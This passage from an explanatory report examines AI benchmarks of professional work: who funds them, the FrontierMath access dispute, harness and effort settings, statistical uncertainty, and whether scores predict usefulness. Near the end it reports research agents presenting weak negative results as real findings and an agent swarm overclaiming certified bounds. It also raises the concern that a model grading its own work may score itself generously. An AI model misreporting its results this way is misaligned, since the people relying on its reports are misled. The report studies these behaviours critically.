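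IBM supplied the data and the lists of true causes, and Artificial Analysis built the test and ran the models. This makes it harder for IBM to favour a product, because it does not choose the harness or decide which scores to publish. But an error in IBM's lists would make every model's score wrong. Outside engineers can look for such errors in the 40 public tasks, though not in the 19 private ones. They can also see what sort of systems IBM supplied. In one public task, the faulty component belongs to "otel-demo", a name that suggests a demonstration program rather than a client's live system.

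DevRev, a business-software company, handled every part of its *Enterprise Agent Benchmark* (2026) itself. The benchmark has 14 tasks set in a fictional payments company, such as finding out what is holding up a deal. DevRev compared its own agent, DevRev Computer, with Anthropic's Claude Code, using the same two Claude models in both.

DevRev reports that agents lost 18 to 19 points when they had to reach the data through realistic interfaces instead of simplified ones. It says this is about ten times the effect of changing the model version, and concludes that how an agent retrieves data predicts performance better than which model it uses. That conclusion favors DevRev, whose product runs on other companies' models. It may be true, but 14 tasks are thin support for it, since a drop of 18 points is equivalent to failing two and a half more of them. Each agent attempted every task ten times,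 which shows how consistent it is on those tasks but not how it would do on others.

The dataset is also less impressive than its size suggests. It has 32,768 support tickets, 8,448 engineering issues and 8,704 sales opportunities, all exact multiples of 256. A real company's record counts would hardly follow that pattern, so a program probably multiplied a smaller set. If so, the benchmark tests whether an agent can filter many records, but those records may have little of the variety of a real company's. DevRev does let anyone download the data and read the records of its runs, so a competitor could repeat the comparison.

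### The argument from conflict of interest

The case against trusting a company's benchmark has three premises and a conclusion.

1. The publisher gains more from some results than from others.
2. It makes choices that affect the results, such as which tasks to keep.
3. Outsiders cannot see those choices well enough to correct for them.
4. The results therefore probably lean towards the publisher's interest, even if everyone involved is honest.

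How well the premises hold depends on what the publisher sells.

An AI laboratory that tests its own models gains from high scores. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) cites reports of companies spending hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to do well on a single benchmark, ARC-AGI. A laboratory also chooses the prompts, the tools and the version of the model to test. In 2025 Meta submitted a version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversational style to LM Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), this version differed substantially from the one Meta released. The same report cites research showing that developers often use nonstandard prompts and that outside testers often get substantially lower scores.

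However, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 came first in GDPval, a benchmark that OpenAI designed, paid for and ran. Patwardhan and colleagues ran Claude through Anthropic's own app so that it could use its newest features for creating files. This is good evidence that they did not bias the original comparison towards OpenAI's models.

But OpenAI and Anthropic both gain if employers believe that AI is close to professional standard, and Claude's lead supports that belief as well as a win for GPT-5 would have. The ranking therefore can't show whether the comparison between AI and people was fair. OpenAI also keeps 1,100 of the 1,320 tasks private, so it could tune later models on tasks that its rivals have never seen. There is no public evidence that it has done so.

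Software vendors such as Salesforce, Databricks and DevRev have less reason than model developers to care whose model wins, but they gain if customers conclude that every model needs the vendor's product. In *OfficeQA Pro*, agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google averaged 34.1% when they worked with the documents directly. Converting the documents with Databricks' software first raised their scores by 16.1% in relative terms, or roughly five or six percentage points.

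Many of the original files included machine-readable text, which Databricks removed to make the test of reading documents fair, it said. The removal also makes conversion software more useful. Databricks disclosed this choice, so another team could repeat the test with the text left in. Until someone does, the 16.1% is weak evidence for a company whose files are already searchable. The 34.1% doesn't involve a Databricks product, although the missing text may have lowered it.

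Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Snorkel AI supply laboratories with experts and training data, and also publish benchmarks or help build them. They have a reason to please the clients they rank, but also a reason to publish low scores, because a laboratory whose model fails at legal work may buy legal training data. A firm that sells such data profits whichever laboratory scores highest. In their talk, the Berkeley researchers described this cycle, in which laboratories adopt a benchmark, collect training data to do better on it, and announce a record.

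Bansal and Maini (2025) warn in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* that a data company may use the same people to write training examples and to judge models, and that those people may prefer a model that has learned their habits. Scale AI, for example, listed OpenAI and Cohere as customers while ranking their models.

Bansal and Maini simulated this with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet standing in for the staff of two data companies. Each stand-in answered the same 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained one copy of a Mistral model on each set of answers. The two copies then responded to 805 new requests, and both stand-ins judged every pair of responses. GPT-4o preferred the copy trained on its own answers 50.7% of the time, while Claude preferred that copy 39.1% of the time. Both judged the same responses, so the 11.6-point gap comes from the choice of judge.

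Models are only a rough substitute for human annotators. A company's many annotators have different tastes, which would probably weaken the effect, and Bansal and Maini found no sign of it in Scale AI's actual rankings. Maini works for DatologyAI, which itself curates training data. The effect should be worst for memos and slides, where judges have the most freedom. It hardly matters for the Kenvue request, because 32.38 is the right answer whatever the judge's taste.

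Evaluators that don't build models or sell training data can have clients too. Artificial Analysis calls itself independent and sells custom benchmarking and advice to companies throughout the AI industry. In November 2026 it launched a benchmark of office work together with Google DeepMind, whose models it also ranks.

### The FrontierMath dispute

The best-documented case of a funder having access to a benchmark involves mathematics rather than professional work. In November 2024, the nonprofit Epoch AI announced FrontierMath as a set of very hard unpublished problems. On December 20, OpenAI reported that its new o3 model had solved about 25% of them. The same day, a new version of the FrontierMath paper acknowledged OpenAI's support, which earlier versions had not mentioned.

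According to The Decoder, a January 2025 post titled *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* complained that more than 60 of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known of OpenAI's role. The post said most of them thought only Epoch AI would use their work. The mathematicians had signed agreements to keep the problems secret and had been told not to discuss them by email.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* set out the terms of OpenAI's involvement. OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems. It could see all the problems and solutions, except the solutions to 50 that Epoch AI was still preparing as a check. Epoch AI needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. It asked before the November announcement and got permission shortly before the o3 launch. Epoch AI could have told contributors that an AI company was paying, but did not do so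 systematically.

Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI replied to the post, writing that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems. Several readers pointed out that OpenAI could still use the problems to choose between versions of a model. OpenAI denied that the data had guided o3's development. Epoch AI's lead mathematician said he believed the 25% score was legitimate, though Epoch AI had not yet verified it.

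The evidence establishes that OpenAI had secret and exclusive access to FrontierMath, but not that OpenAI misused that access. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) goes further than this evidence supports when it treats the episode as a warning sign that powerful companies use benchmarks for their own ends. The access still damaged the benchmark, because outsiders could not rule out misuse. In *What is Epoch?* (2025), Epoch AI's director acknowledged that the arrangement had "diminished confidence in FrontierMath results for OpenAI models". Scores for other companies' models did not have this problem.

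In June 2026 Epoch AI released a corrected version of Tiers 1-3 of its FrontierMath benchmark after finding errors in 42% of the problems. According to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, it corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12. Outsiders could have found few of these errors, because only a dozen problems in the current set are public. OpenAI could read most of the problems, and Epoch AI lists a FrontierMath data audit among its 2026 projects with OpenAI.

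Epoch AI has since changed its terms, promising to keep ownership of future benchmarks, give AI companies equal access and name the funders at release. A grant from the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences supported a later set of unsolved mathematics problems on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page. Any company can pay to use the programs that check solutions, and Epoch AI has committed not to give anyone exclusive access.

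### Money, access and openness

Companies can fairly reply that many of these benchmarks would not exist without them. Epoch AI approached several possible funders before agreeing terms with OpenAI. A reader of the January post used job adverts to estimate that FrontierMath had cost between $400,000 and $2 million. Few university groups have that much to spend on one test.

Donors with no model to sell can also fund benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Funders* page lists a $22.7 million grant from the foundation Coefficient Giving in October 2026, over ten times the highest estimate for FrontierMath. However, that money supports the whole organisation, and few benchmark teams could raise as much.

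Companies' access to specialist knowledge is a stronger argument for involving them. Salesforce knows how companies structure their customer records, and IBM knows how large computer systems fail. An outside team could learn much of this from practitioners, but it would need longer and might miss things. Companies can probably help most by donating their knowledge or co-designing the benchmark while another organisation runs the test, as in ITBench-AA.

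Outsiders can see more of a publisher's choices when it publishes the tasks. In a draft, Mercor planned to release only 90 of 315 APEX-Agents tasks, but it published the final set, so anyone can look for tasks that seem to favour a client. They still can't see the draft tasks that Mercor rejected, and a publisher could bias a benchmark just by choosing which tasks to reject.

### What a reader needs to know

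A reader could judge most company benchmarks from the answers to six questions.

- Who paid for the benchmark, and who owns the tasks?
- Who could see the tasks and solutions, from what date, and what does a written agreement allow them to do with them?
- Which of the tested companies buy data, experts or advice from the publisher?
- What did each company named as a partner contribute?
- Could a funder or partner delay or block a result?
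- Did the records come from a real company, from public sources or from a model?

Bansal and Maini propose that evaluators publish a "Financial Incentive Statement", which would answer the question about clients. Epoch AI's list of funders is close to such a statement. In it, Epoch AI names OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic as organisations it has worked with, describes each project, and says that it invests in AI stocks. But it gives amounts only for donations, so a reader cannot tell whether OpenAI provides 2% of Epoch AI's income or 40%.

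*IBIB* discloses more about its conflicts of interest than most company benchmarks do. It states that every author works for Iterate.ai, that several of the systems it ranks belong to competitors, and that Iterate.ai paid the $245.99 cost of running the models. Readers therefore know that the results might favor Iterate.ai, but they cannot check this without the documents. Repeating the test on other documents may also be difficult because, according to the paper, several providers' agreements restrict benchmarking of their services.

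## How a published result is checked

Knowing who paid for a benchmark helps a reader decide how closely to check a score, but checking it requires other information. Even with realistic tasks and correct scoring, a score can be misleading if the testers chose an unusual setting, made too few attempts or missed a technical fault.

### The model and its settings

Most current models have an effort setting that controls how much they reason before acting, so a model's name does not fully identify what the testers ran. On the leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1*, a test of office work, Claude Opus 5.5 is rated 1,681 at high effort and 1,796 at maximum effort, a difference about as large as the gap between first and eighth place.

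More effort usually improves a model's score, but not always. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models at three effort levels, and 18 scored higher at the highest level than at the lowest. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, rose from 50.5% to 66.4%. The exception was Gemini 4 Carbon, which fell from 60.4% to 56.3%.

The company that hosts a model can also affect its results. Two hosts may run the same model with different limits on how much text it can take in, or one may store the model's numbers less precisely to save money. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes, therefore advises testers in *Best Practice* (2026) to record the host as well as the model version and settings.

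Readers can use published settings to rule out some explanations for a low score. In APEX-Agents, for example, Grok 4's lower output limit probably made little difference. Grok 4 could write at most 16,000 tokens at a time, against 128,000 for GPT-5, but Vidgen and colleagues report that it wrote only about 2,500 tokens on average over a whole run.

### How much the harness changes a score

ShellBench is unusual because it runs the same models in several harnesses (Pi, Hermes, OpenClaw, Claude Code and Codex). Its 100 tasks are everyday errands, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting messages and saved web pages. Koc and colleagues gave the models three attempts at each task and effort level, for a total of 84,600 attempts across all models and harnesses.

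The best and worst models were typically 47.9 percentage points apart within the same harness, while the best and worst harnesses were typically 8.3 points apart for the same model. The variation between repeated attempts suggests that chance alone would produce a gap of two or three points between five equally good harnesses, so most of the 8.3-point gap probably reflects real differences between harnesses.

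The choice of harness therefore matters much less than the choice between a strong model and a weak one, but it can decide which of two strong models scores higher. GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 65.3% to 61.0% in Pi but lost by 55.4% to 63.0% in Claude Code. Among the five highest-scoring models, the typical gap was 9.6 points between harnesses and 7.9 between models. The gap between models was smaller partly because Koc and colleagues picked those five for their high scores, which were bound to be close together.

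No harness was best for every model, and the five harnesses' averages ranged only from 42.2% to 44.7%. Claude Fable 5.2 did not do best in Claude Code, which comes from the same developer. Several of the researchers maintain OpenClaw, which came third. A company that has already chosen its harness should look for scores from that harness, since an average over five doesn't show how a model performs in any one of them.

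### How many attempts

Gemini 3 Flash's original APEX-Agents scores were a Pass@1 of 24.0%, a Pass@8 of 36.7% and a Pass^8 of 13.4%, all from the same runs. The agent therefore passed 13.4% of the tasks every time, never passed 63.3%, and passed the other 23.3% only sometimes. It succeeded in about 45% of its attempts at that last group.

If every task had been equally hard for the agent, with a 24% chance of success on each attempt, it would have passed 89% of the tasks at least once in eight attempts (1 − 0.76⁸) and almost none all eight times. The actual figures are very different. On most requests the agent almost always succeeds or almost always fails, so 24.0% is an average across requests rather than its chance on any given one.

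Pass@1 is the right figure for someone who will run the agent once and use the result. Pass@8 is useful when a person or program can easily recognise the correct result among eight, as with code that has good tests. It is little help to a banker with eight different P/E ratios, who would have to calculate the ratio to know which was right. Pass^8 measures how much of the work the agent does reliably.

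These measures can also rank models differently. GPT-5.2 had a higher Pass@8 than Gemini 3 Flash (40.0% against 36.7%) but a lower Pass^8 (11.0% against 13.4%). If an announcement omits the number of attempts or how they were combined, readers can't tell which measure the score refers to. Researchers at Princeton, commenting on draft US guidance for benchmarks, called accuracy "necessary but insufficient" and asked for reliability to be a main objective.

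### How uncertain the figure is

A benchmark contains only some of the tasks it could have contained, and a different selection would have given a different score. If an agent passes a share p of n independent tasks, with one attempt at each, the standard error of its pass rate is

standard error = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

The 95% margin of error is about 1.96 times the standard error. At a pass rate of 50%, a benchmark with 14 tasks, like DevRev's, has a margin of about 26 percentage points either way, and one with 480 tasks has a margin of about 4.5. The formula is only approximate for as few as 14 tasks. Halving the margin requires four times as many tasks.

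Repeating the tasks helps less than adding new ones. Let B be the variance in the chance of passing from one task to another, W the average variance between attempts at the same task, and k the number of attempts at each task. Then

standard error = √(B ÷ n + W ÷ (nk))

More attempts per task shrink only the second term. With eight attempts at each of the 480 tasks, Gemini 3 Flash's margin was 3.3 points. It would have been about 3.8 with one attempt and, by this formula, about 3.2 with unlimited attempts. Treating the 3,840 runs as independent tasks would have given a margin of 1.4, which is far too small.

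The true margin may be wider than 3.3 points because the tasks are not fully independent. They come from 33 simulated projects, and an agent that misreads one project's folder may fail several of that project's tasks. With m tasks per project and a correlation r between results in the same project, the margin grows by a factor of about √(1 + (m − 1)r). APEX-Agents has an average of 14.5 tasks per project, so even a correlation of 0.05 would widen the margin to about 4.3 points. NIST, the US standards institute, tried more elaborate statistical methods on results from 22 language models and found that these methods often measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

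### Why 24.0% and 23.0% are a tie

Gemini 3 Flash scored 24.0% (95% interval 20.7% to 27.3%) and GPT-5.2 scored 23.0% (19.8% to 26.2%), so the intervals mostly overlap. Vidgen and colleagues also compared the two agents with McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks that one agent passed and the other failed. The p-value was 0.555, meaning that two equally good agents would differ by at least this much more than half the time. Establishing a one-point difference would take nearly 14,000 tasks per agent if each agent attempted a separate set of tasks once.

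Two scores can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap. Claude Opus 4.5's interval of 15.5% to 21.3% overlaps GPT-5.2's, but the difference between their scores was statistically significant (p = 0.007). The separate intervals don't account for both agents having done the same tasks. A batch of hard tasks would have lowered both scores and left the gap between them much the same.

With eight agents there are 28 pairs to compare. Even if all the agents were equally good, testing each pair at the usual 5% level would produce one or two false differences on average. Vidgen and colleagues corrected for this. Companies usually make no such correction when they announce that their model beat one rival out of the many they could have picked.

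### Whether anyone read the run records

Testers read run records to find cheating, and NIST built a tool to search its past evaluations for it. Testers can also use the records to spot technical causes of a low score. In ShellBench, Meta's Muse Wonder Full scored 56.0% in the Pi harness and only 38.1% in Claude Code. In Claude Code, 18.9% of its attempts failed every criterion, against at most 0.4% in any other harness. That looks more like missing files or a compatibility fault than bad judgement, but the published totals are not enough to confirm this.

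Even without the full records, results for individual criteria can change how readers interpret a score. In ShellBench's restaurant task, 828 of 846 attempts chose the right restaurant, but only 220 passed. 518 attempts failed only because they did not name all the required source files. These failures are legitimate, since the request asked for the files behind the decision. But a reader who saw only the 26% pass rate would probably think that agents were bad at choosing restaurants.

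Records can also justify a rule that looks arbitrary. In APEX-Agents, 29.8% of Kimi K2 Thinking's runs failed because they reached the limit of 250 steps. The researchers inspected the runs and found that agents past that point were typically stuck in a loop.

An outsider can make these checks only if the testers kept records. The International Network recommends storing each model's inputs, outputs and actions, the judge's records, and the exact version of the test code.

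### What outside evaluators do

Some outside evaluators rerun another team's benchmark. Artificial Analysis ran APEX-Agents itself, and its *APEX-Agents-AA Benchmark* page lists Qwen4 Max first with 59.1% and Gemini 3.5 Flash second with 47.1%. On Mercor's own page, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 84.2%. The two leading scores belong to different models, so the gap doesn't show that either organisation is wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon is missing from Artificial Analysis' top three, presumably because they haven't run it.

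Some people check a published result by examining the benchmark's tasks. Epoch AI did this with GDPval and found tasks that assume a date that has now passed. A rerun would probably have missed this problem, since it uses the same tasks and scoring as the original.

Outside evaluators also write private tests. According to Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026), experts from companies including Google and McKinsey spent months developing AA-Briefcase's 91 tasks. The tasks belong to four multi-week projects with nearly 2,000 source files in total. An agent can take up to 500 turns per task. Its rating combines the share of rubric criteria it met with comparisons of its analysis and presentation against other models' work.

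The rating is only relative, as in GDPval-AA. At the launch in June, the leading model, Claude Fable 5, met every criterion on just 3% of the tasks. According to the launch report, strong models met about 55% of the criteria that depended only on the request, but about 40% of those that required information from five or more files.

Artificial Analysis keeps all 91 tasks private to prevent contamination, but has published the harness and a separate sample project. Outsiders can therefore inspect the method but not repeat the result. The rating's margin of about 10 points also doesn't make up for having only four projects, since another project might suit a different model.

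Two careful outside tests can rank the same models in opposite orders. AA-Briefcase ranks Claude Sonnet 5.5 first, Opus 5.5 second and Fable 5.2 third. ShellBench ranks Fable first with an average score of 61.9%, followed by Opus at 47.0% and Sonnet at 37.9%. Both rankings may be right, because the tests cover different work and use different effort settings and scoring methods. For someone choosing between these models, the test closer to their own work is the better starting point.

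### When a developer and an outsider disagree

A developer's figure can be fairly compared with an outsider's only if both used the same model, tasks, settings, harness and judge, and published pairs seldom match on all of these. OpenAI reported a win rate of 84.9% for GPT-5.5 on GDPval's tasks, while Artificial Analysis' June rating implied 95.5%. The harness and judges may have differed, so the gap is poor evidence about whether OpenAI reports its results fairly.

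A lower score from an outsider would also be ambiguous, because the developer might have chosen conditions that favored the model or the outsider might have set it up badly. The best way to find out which is to start from one team's setup and change one thing at a time until the scores match.

The International Network advises testers to compare early results with the developer's figures and investigate large differences. This catches faulty setups, but a tester who looks for mistakes only when the scores disagree will tend to correct the errors that lower a score and leave those that bring it close to the developer's. Later agreement between the two scores is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. Testers could avoid this by checking a fixed sample of runs whether or not the scores match.

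Cost limits how much testing outsiders can repeat. Running Claude Fable 5 on AA-Briefcase cost more than $31 per task at launch, or over $2,800 for one pass through all 91 tasks.

### What official guidance asks for

No official document found so far requires the publisher of a professional benchmark to report any of this. The closest US guidance is NIST AI 800-2, a draft released for comment in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as voluntary and applicable to both language models and agents. The draft covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results.

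The International Network's guidance of July 2026 builds on that draft and is more specific. It asks testers to:

- define what they are measuring before they start;
- run several trials of each item and report the uncertainty;
- check a model judge against human verdicts on a representative sample;
- read transcripts, especially of failed or odd runs;
- adjust prompts and settings on different items from those used for the final score.

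The network says that ignoring the last of these is one of the most common and consequential mistakes in getting the best out of a model. As a starting point, it suggests using 70–80% of the items for adjustments and 20–30% for the reported score. A small benchmark of 14 professional tasks would then have only three or four left for the score. Vidgen and colleagues write that they "lightly optimized" the agents' instructions, but they don't say which tasks they used. The instructions are short and general, so the effect was probably small.

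The network's document formally excludes agent evaluations, although it notes that many of the practices apply to them. For problems specific to agents, it refers readers to other sources, including the checklist by Zhu and colleagues.

The closest thing to a requirement is in the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. According to the network, the code's safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity (whether results carry over to real conditions) and reproducibility. That chapter concerns safety, so it would not normally apply to a claim about banking work.

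NIST has since published other drafts. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes one that helps organisations build evaluations around their own objectives. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announces another, which is open for comment until February 22, 2027. NIST also runs a voluntary programme that tests models on data they have not seen, but PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that it will start with models that interpret images.

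### Checking one published claim

Koc and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol passed 61.4% of ShellBench attempts at an estimated $0.19 each, while GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5% at $1.10 each. A buyer could easily conclude that Sol does the same work for about a sixth of the price.

The paper lists the model, settings and harnesses. Both figures are averages over three effort levels and five harnesses, so the first step is to look at each harness's results separately.

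| Harness | Sol: passed | Astra: passed | Sol: cost | Astra: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pi | 62.6% | 65.3% | $0.10 | $0.60 |
| Hermes | 64.7% | 64.7% | $0.15 | $0.86 |
| OpenClaw | 63.0% | 62.4% | $0.33 | $1.94 |
| Claude Code | 53.2% | 55.4% | $0.21 | $1.27 |
| Codex | 63.6% | 64.7% | $0.15 | $0.83 |

The claim about cost holds up well. Astra costs between 5.5 and 6.1 times as much in every harness, so the average is close to the ratio in each one. The costs are estimates from list prices and leave out grading and some retries.

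Each model made 4,500 attempts, 45 on each task. Even if all the attempts were independent, the margin of error on the difference between the two models would be about 2 points, so Astra's 1.1-point lead could easily be chance. But with only 100 tasks, Astra could still be several points better at errands in general. It was also more consistent, passing all three attempts 48.8% of the time, compared with 45.8% for Sol.

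The archived records are incomplete. They reproduce the published pass rates for 79 of the 94 combinations of model and harness, including all 59 from an earlier version of the study with 12 models. Sol and Astra were probably among those 12, because their prices are from the earlier of the study's two dates. The archive does not identify which attempts were retries or hit technical faults.

The judge is a bigger concern, because Sol itself graded 90 of the 100 tasks. It agreed with human graders on 89.9% of the criteria they checked, but the paper does not report agreement separately for each model graded. If Sol grades its own work too generously, its true score is lower than reported. Koc and colleagues also used Sol's attempts when screening tasks for difficulty, which may have lowered its score. A second judge from another company could regrade a sample of both models' work fairly cheaply.

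Google's Kaggle team ran tasks intended for public release and helped verify early results, but no one has independently rerun all 100 tasks. For now, the evidence supports the claim that Sol costs about a sixth as much per attempt and scores about the same on these tasks, provided it graded itself fairly. A bank would need a similar comparison on its own kind of work before switching to Sol.

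## Whether scores predict usefulness at work

A bank could check everything about a benchmark and still not know whether a high-scoring agent would help its analysts. To find out, someone has to test the benchmark's criterion validity by comparing scores with an outcome measured outside the benchmark, such as whether clients accepted the agent's work.

The comparison can support two different claims. The first is that the agent with the higher score is also the more useful one, which is all an employer needs to know to choose between two agents. The second is that the score predicts how much similar work an agent would do acceptably, so an agent that passes 60% of the tasks would do about 60% of that work acceptably. An employer deciding whether to use an agent at all needs this estimate.

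Evidence that a benchmark ranks models by their usefulness can look stronger than it is. Newer models tend to do better at nearly everything, so almost any benchmark will correlate with usefulness across models from several years. Comparing models released at about the same time is a fairer test.

### What to compare a score with

Whether a client or manager accepts the work is the outcome closest to what most benchmarks claim to measure. But reviewers disagree, and they sometimes accept work with unnoticed faults.

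Time saved is closer to what an employer pays for than a benchmark score is. Measuring it takes a trial in which people do some work with the agent and some without, because their own estimates of the time saved are unreliable. On an Epoch AI podcast, research engineer Tom Adamczewski guessed that AI had doubled his speed at building a benchmark, but he was very uncertain because earlier research had found that people judge this badly.

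Counting errors found later captures harm that a quick review misses. However, a wrong liability cap in a contract may go unnoticed until a dispute years later, when nobody uses that model any more. Firms that check more carefully also find more errors, so they can appear to do worse than careless firms.

### Whether maintainers would merge the code

The most direct evidence comes from software, where a project's maintainers decide which changes to merge into the official code. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 changes written by AI: all 265 that had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 that had failed. The changes came from five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had each attempted the same 95 tasks.

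They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, without being told which changes came from people, and accepted only 68% of them. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68 to allow for inconsistency among reviewers, so a raw rate of 34% becomes 50%.

On average, the models passed the tests on about 56% of tasks. Maintainers would have merged about 21%, or just over 30% after the adjustment. The average gap between the test score and the adjusted rate was 24.2 percentage points, so maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

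The 68% is uncertain because it is based on 47 changes. If the true figure were anywhere from 54% to 80%, the models' adjusted rate would be between 26% and 39%, still far below their test scores.

Some maintainers rejected changes only for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, which might not bother a company that needs a bug fixed today. Other changes broke other code or did not fix the reported bug. To see whether small complaints explained the result, METR also counted a change as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. Scores were still roughly half of those based on the tests.

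The review was easier on the agents than a normal one because maintainers ignored missing tests, but harsher because the agents had one attempt, while a human programmer normally gets comments and tries again. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems, and does not claim that the agents were incapable of writing mergeable code. A rejected change may therefore need only another hour of work.

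The study is stronger evidence about the size of the gap between test scores and acceptance than about whether scores rank models correctly. Five models are too few to establish how well test scores predict acceptance, but models with similar scores can differ in code quality. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 tasks and Claude Opus 4 on 60, yet GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models in the maintainers' reviews. Acceptance may also have been rising more slowly than test scores, by 9.6 points a year, but most of that difference disappeared when METR included only models that had been the best at their release. All five models are now more than a year old, so the exact gap may have changed.

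### From acceptance to time saved

Acceptance rates also help explain how an agent with a good score can waste time. Suppose a programmer tries the agent first and writes the change from scratch if the result is unacceptable. If the programmer needs h minutes to write a change, the agent's work is acceptable with probability q, and instructing the agent and checking its work takes c minutes, then

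time saved per task = qh − c

If a change takes a programmer an hour to write, an agent with a 56% chance of success saves time on average when instructing it and checking its work take less than about 34 minutes. At a 30% chance, the limit is 18 minutes. This calculation assumes that rejected work is worthless, which is too pessimistic when the programmer can repair it.

In early 2025 METR ran a field trial in which experienced open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI. The result surprised METR's researchers and others, because the best models of the time could complete 40% to 52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified on their own. The researchers now think it is slightly less surprising, given that maintainers would reject some of the code that passes the benchmark's tests. They are right not to claim more, because the trial measured people using AI on their own projects,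 while the benchmark measured agents working alone. Few other trials have compared benchmark scores with measured productivity for the same models, so the relationship between the two is largely unknown.

### Building the maintainer's standard into the test

Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, tried to close the gap by having maintainers write the scoring criteria. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a first version of the benchmark with 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. Maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task and divided its criteria into blockers, which would stop them from merging a change, and lesser points of quality. A change that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets.

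The scoring deals with several faults of older coding tests. If an agent names a new function differently from what the tests expect, as could happen in the pylint problem from SWE-bench Verified, a model adapts the tests to the agent's choice before running them. Other checks limit which files the agent may touch. An agent's own tests must fail on the old, faulty code, since a test that passes there would not have caught the bug. While building a task, its author also tries to write a bad solution that passes and a good one that the scoring wrongly rejects.

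One task is to write a single function that prints all of a program's warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line of a long warning through the new function and printed the remaining lines directly to the screen. The user sees the same text, but if a programmer later changed the function, the change would affect only the first line. The maintainer considered this a reason not to merge the change, though other maintainers might well have merged it and fixed the code themselves.

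Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks from more projects and 43% more blockers per the announcement. It also puts more weight on thoroughness. If a request mentions a bug in one place and the same bug exists in a parallel piece of code, the agent should find and fix both. Eight models appear in the comparison between the old and new versions:

| | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Points lost |
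|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a higher score of 49.1%.

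These figures are not the share of changes that maintainers would merge, because acceptable changes can still lose points for quality. Opus 5.5 must therefore have cleared every blocker in at least 45.5% of its attempts, and probably in more. Scores also depend heavily on the tasks and on how demanding the maintainers are. SWE-2 did not change, but its score fell by more than half from one version of the benchmark to the next.

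FrontierCode may be stricter than the projects it draws on. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change that the project merged. Some of those differences correct faults, including a security hole that one of Cognition's review agents found.

FrontierCode has better content than SWE-bench but no published evidence of criterion validity. In their announcement, Lu and colleagues do not compare its scoring with maintainers' decisions on the same changes. Criteria that a maintainer writes in advance may not match what the same person would decide after seeing the finished change. Cognition could check this by repeating METR's blind review on a sample of its own tasks. Outsiders can't easily do so because Lu and colleagues do not plan to release the tasks.

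### When the work is open-ended

Most benchmarks of AI research give an agent a number to improve, such as the speed of training a small model, and agents have beaten human experts at some of these tasks. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested whether agents could also handle a whole research question. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each to an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, computing power for experiments and access to the web. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded its work, acting as conference reviewers.

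The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, with overall grades of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed much the same directions as the human researchers, but tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent.

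The agents got feedback on their drafts from AI reviewers, but it did not save the projects. The reviewers never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds, and they raised many of the objections that the human authors later made. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats to their existing results.

The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own answers, so they may have been hard on a different approach. Conference reviewing is also inconsistent. Two NeurIPS committees that judged the same submissions disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Bias alone probably doesn't explain grades as low as 2 and 1, and Kirgis and colleagues saw nearly all the same failures when they repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness. Still, two questions are a very small sample, and stronger models have come out since.

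*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) offers more favourable evidence. Groups of agents produced possible new results in several unrelated fields without ideas from the human researchers. It is not yet known how many of these results will pass review. In one project, the agents reported certified bounds for 269 of 289 optimisation problems, then repaired their program and withdrew the claim.

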